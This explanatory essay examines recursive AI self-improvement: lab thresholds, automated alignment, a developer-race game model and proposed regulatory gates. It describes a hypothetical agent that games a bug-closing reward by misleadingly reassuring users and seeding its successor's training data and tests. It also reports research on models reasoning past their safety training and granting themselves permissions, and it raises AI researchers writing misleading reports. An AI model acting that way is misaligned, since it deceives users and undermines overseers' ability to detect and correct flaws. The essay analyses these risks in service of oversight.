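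*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI's framework never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. It also found that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators, while biology and cybersecurity each had at least two. OpenAI's new embedded assessors partly address this, but their work on alignment and monitoring doesn't by itself give an outsider the power to decide that OpenAI has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

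OpenAI has reached a Critical threshold once, in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for the model's release. This is consistent with its framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The response also suggests that reaching Critical for self-improvement might lead to a pause and new controls rather than a lasting stop. The framework's wording may change before then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had decided to rewrite the framework after Astra came close to the cybersecurity threshold.

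### How a flawed goal could reach a successor

A system can stay below every threshold and still have a goal its developers didn't intend. If it helps build its successor, it may pass that goal on.

Suppose the calendar company rewards its agent for every bug report closed. The agent discovers that some users will withdraw a report if it tells them confidently that the calendar is right. When it writes training examples for the next version, it includes these conversations as successes. It also adds a note to the harness about how to reassure users, and it favors test cases that count a closed report as a solved problem. The next version is better at closing reports, so it passes the tests and replaces the old one.

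Engineers who then check the new version's code will find nothing wrong, because the flaw is in the data, the note and the tests. The flaw also helped the new version win. The engineers would be more likely to find it by calling users whose reports the agent had closed.

The total risk depends on the number of rounds as well as the risk in each. If every round has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw that goes unnoticed, the chance of at least one in 50 rounds is about 39 percent. Adding an independent check that catches nine in ten of these flaws reduces it to about 5 percent. Fifty rounds would take 50 years at one a year, but less than a year at one a week. This calculation treats the rounds as independent. The real risk could be lower if later versions find and repair inherited flaws, or higher if each flaw makes the next one harder to detect.

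Some evidence suggests that ordinary improvements can disturb a model's values. Conitzer cites research by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach on "self-jailbreaking", in which models given harmless reasoning training then reasoned their way out of their safety training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own system prompts, or standing instructions, over many rounds. When told to pursue happiness, GPT-5.1 began granting itself permissions, such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work." It did not do this when told to pursue freedom or improvement, and no other model in the study did it at all.

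The permissions themselves are harmless, but the experiment shows that a short initial instruction can still shape what a model writes into its own prompt 20 rounds later. The effects differ between models, and people might not predict them. The experiment involved only prompts, which anyone can read, whereas an inherited goal in a model's weights would be much harder to spot.

### Should AI do the alignment work?

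Alignment research is work on making an AI's goals match what people want. If AI speeds up the rest of AI research, people doing alignment without it may fall behind, so many researchers who care about safety want AI to do this work too.

The case for doing so is partly practical. Claude's agents far outscored two human researchers on the alignment problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Better abilities may also fix some safety failures directly. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, argue that users can trick models into breaking their rules partly because the models fail to detect the trick. They also suggest that an AI with superhuman skill in machine learning theory could help people develop provably safe systems.

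Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues disagree in their 2026 paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Part of the difficulty is feedback, since no program can measure how well a model's goals match human wishes in the way that one can count the bugs an agent has fixed. A misaligned AI researcher might also write a convincing but misleading report. Claude's success was on a problem with a clear score.

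Conitzer's objection is more basic: he calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all later alignment work and then step back, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, and they have to get it right before they know what the later systems will be like. Leading models have shown several safety failures in the past two years that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. He considers an automated process a "Hail Mary", but would rather have one than none if RSI goes ahead anyway.

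His argument is strong against complete automation but much weaker against partial automation, which he thinks is a good idea. A team that uses AI to search for flaws and then checks the findings is still doing alignment work. The dispute is therefore about how long people will be able to check the results. The difficulty of checking them also weakens people's veto.

### Build it, share the work or hold off

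In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further.

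The statement goes beyond the usual promise to align AI. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the statement's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond people's understanding. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

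But the proposal doesn't yet contain a rule that could stop anyone. It leaves open both the first threshold and the evidence a developer would need to pass the first check, which concerns how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity alone would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, so a model could become far better at research without appearing to approach the limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems fair as a description of what the proposal currently prevents, but too harsh overall because the proposal accepts limits in principle.

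Piper thinks such promises conflict with the laboratories' plans. She argues that automating AI research necessarily means less human oversight, and that people at OpenAI and Anthropic would eventually do little more than read experimental results and review reports. People could still keep all four of the roadmap's powers then, but they would depend on the AI's reports to use them well.

**Weston and Foerster want people to keep doing research alongside AI.** They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI to do research with people. People and AI would choose problems together, design the tests, run the experiments, study the failures and write the AI's values. Developers would create benchmarks for how well an AI collaborates and train models to do better on them, as they already do for coding. They aim for better research rather than more of it, and they want people to become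 more capable along with the AI.

Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement should be safer, because people can steer at every step. They also argue that it should be faster, because humans and AI are good at different things and AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself alone. The argument about speed has weakened since they wrote. Claude Opus 5.5 now chooses experiments more efficiently than recruited human experts on small research problems, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Once people slow the research down, safety would be a company's only reason to keep them involved.

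Co-improvement also aims for superintelligence. Its proponents expect a successful version to end with a system that can improve itself, as the autonomous route would. They disagree with supporters of the autonomous route about how to get there, and they hope that people who took part in every step will be better able to guide the result.

Others think nobody should start, at least under present conditions. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote in a viral post that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Conitzer, the post made many more people aware of the issue. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted a physics professor who called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

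Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches a similar position by elimination. "Handoverism" is his word for planning to let AIs take charge. He thinks most AI companies know this is a bad solution but have no better one. In his view, every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

It is hard to say what would persuade these critics to go ahead. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group's task was to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including fixing cybersecurity weaknesses, understanding how to align far more advanced AI, and making sure that such AI would not take over most of the universe with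 space probes.

Conitzer thinks the list was varied because people were imagining different outcomes. Some had in mind a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. A third possibility was AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp. Better cybersecurity might be enough preparation for the first but would do very little about the third. He wants a clearer idea of which to expect before anyone starts.

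### A game between two developers

Many people who consider RSI dangerous still expect it to happen, because each developer fears that another will go first. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts gains 1, and each start causes expected damage *r* to both players. The table shows one player's payoff, and the other's is symmetric.

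| Assumption | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| A second start adds no risk, *r* = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. A self-interested player therefore starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is above 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by starting but both would be better off if neither did. Above 1, even a self-interested player does better by not starting.

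The last row fits a situation in which RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. If one player starts, the other adds no danger by starting too, so it might as well collect the benefit. Both players can therefore end up starting, although both would prefer that neither had. They can also avoid this outcome, because holding off is the best choice for each player as long as the other holds off too.

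Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Either would refuse to light candles if they lived there alone. But if one is going to light them anyway, the other loses nothing more by joining in. He suggests they could get into this situation by habit, after years of lighting candles too small to do any harm. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead with less dangerous systems.

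The game also shows that the greater the danger, the less a player needs to trust the other in order to hold off. In the last row, starting gives −1/2 either way, while holding off gives −3/2 if the other starts and 0 if it doesn't. Holding off is therefore better if the chance that the other starts is below one third. If *r* were 10, which is closer to what many at the FAR.AI event believed, holding off would be better for any chance below 90 percent.

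"They will do it anyway" is also a weaker argument than the last row suggests, because a second project would probably add some risk. Conitzer thinks the truth lies between the two extremes. Joining in is worthwhile only if the second project adds less than a tenth of the first project's risk when *r* is 10, or less than two thirds when *r* is 3/2.

The players may disagree about *r*, though, and trust would not fix that. A company that estimates *r* at 1/4 will expect to gain from starting, no matter what its rival does. The game also treats starting as a single decision, whereas laboratories automate their research gradually. Conitzer points out that people could make starting a clear-cut decision by defining a red line.

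### Agreements and governments

A company that holds off alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute costs, which a competitor could avoid by monitoring less. In July, the essay on Huxiu found no public evidence that any leading company had slowed work on its models on its own because of the risks of RSI. OpenAI has since done so temporarily. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, it stopped training and testing its strongest models while it improved their safety and security, and says this hurt its competitive position. Anthropic has called for a coordinated slowdown or pause that others could verify.

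The Huxiu essay argues that the companies' thresholds focus too much on capability, and proposes regulating the improvement loop itself. It sets out five tiers, which are separate from the roadmap's levels. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra restrictions. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal would run in isolation and keep logs, and those that propose hypotheses and change their own structure would face resource limits and compulsory outside tests. A system that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. In the top tier, the rules would in principle forbid unsupervised development of full RSI and require joint international evaluation of every experiment.

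The essay also describes four "gates" that resemble the roadmap's four powers. They would limit which changes a system can make, what resources it can use, how far one system can both make and judge a change, and when a major change can go into use without human approval. The third gate is the most useful addition, because it would stop a system from completing the whole loop by itself. But a regulator would need to see what happens inside the laboratories to enforce it, so the essay calls for tamper-proof logs and real access to models for outside organisations.

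No government has yet adopted rules of this kind for self-improving AI. The clearest official statement came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, on 30 November 2026, the same day as OpenAI's. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and asked countries to agree that people must always keep control. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

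An agreement that left out China would not solve the problem in Conitzer's game. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, rejected AI warnings aimed at China but called for cooperation on global AI governance, according to The Rundown AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI.
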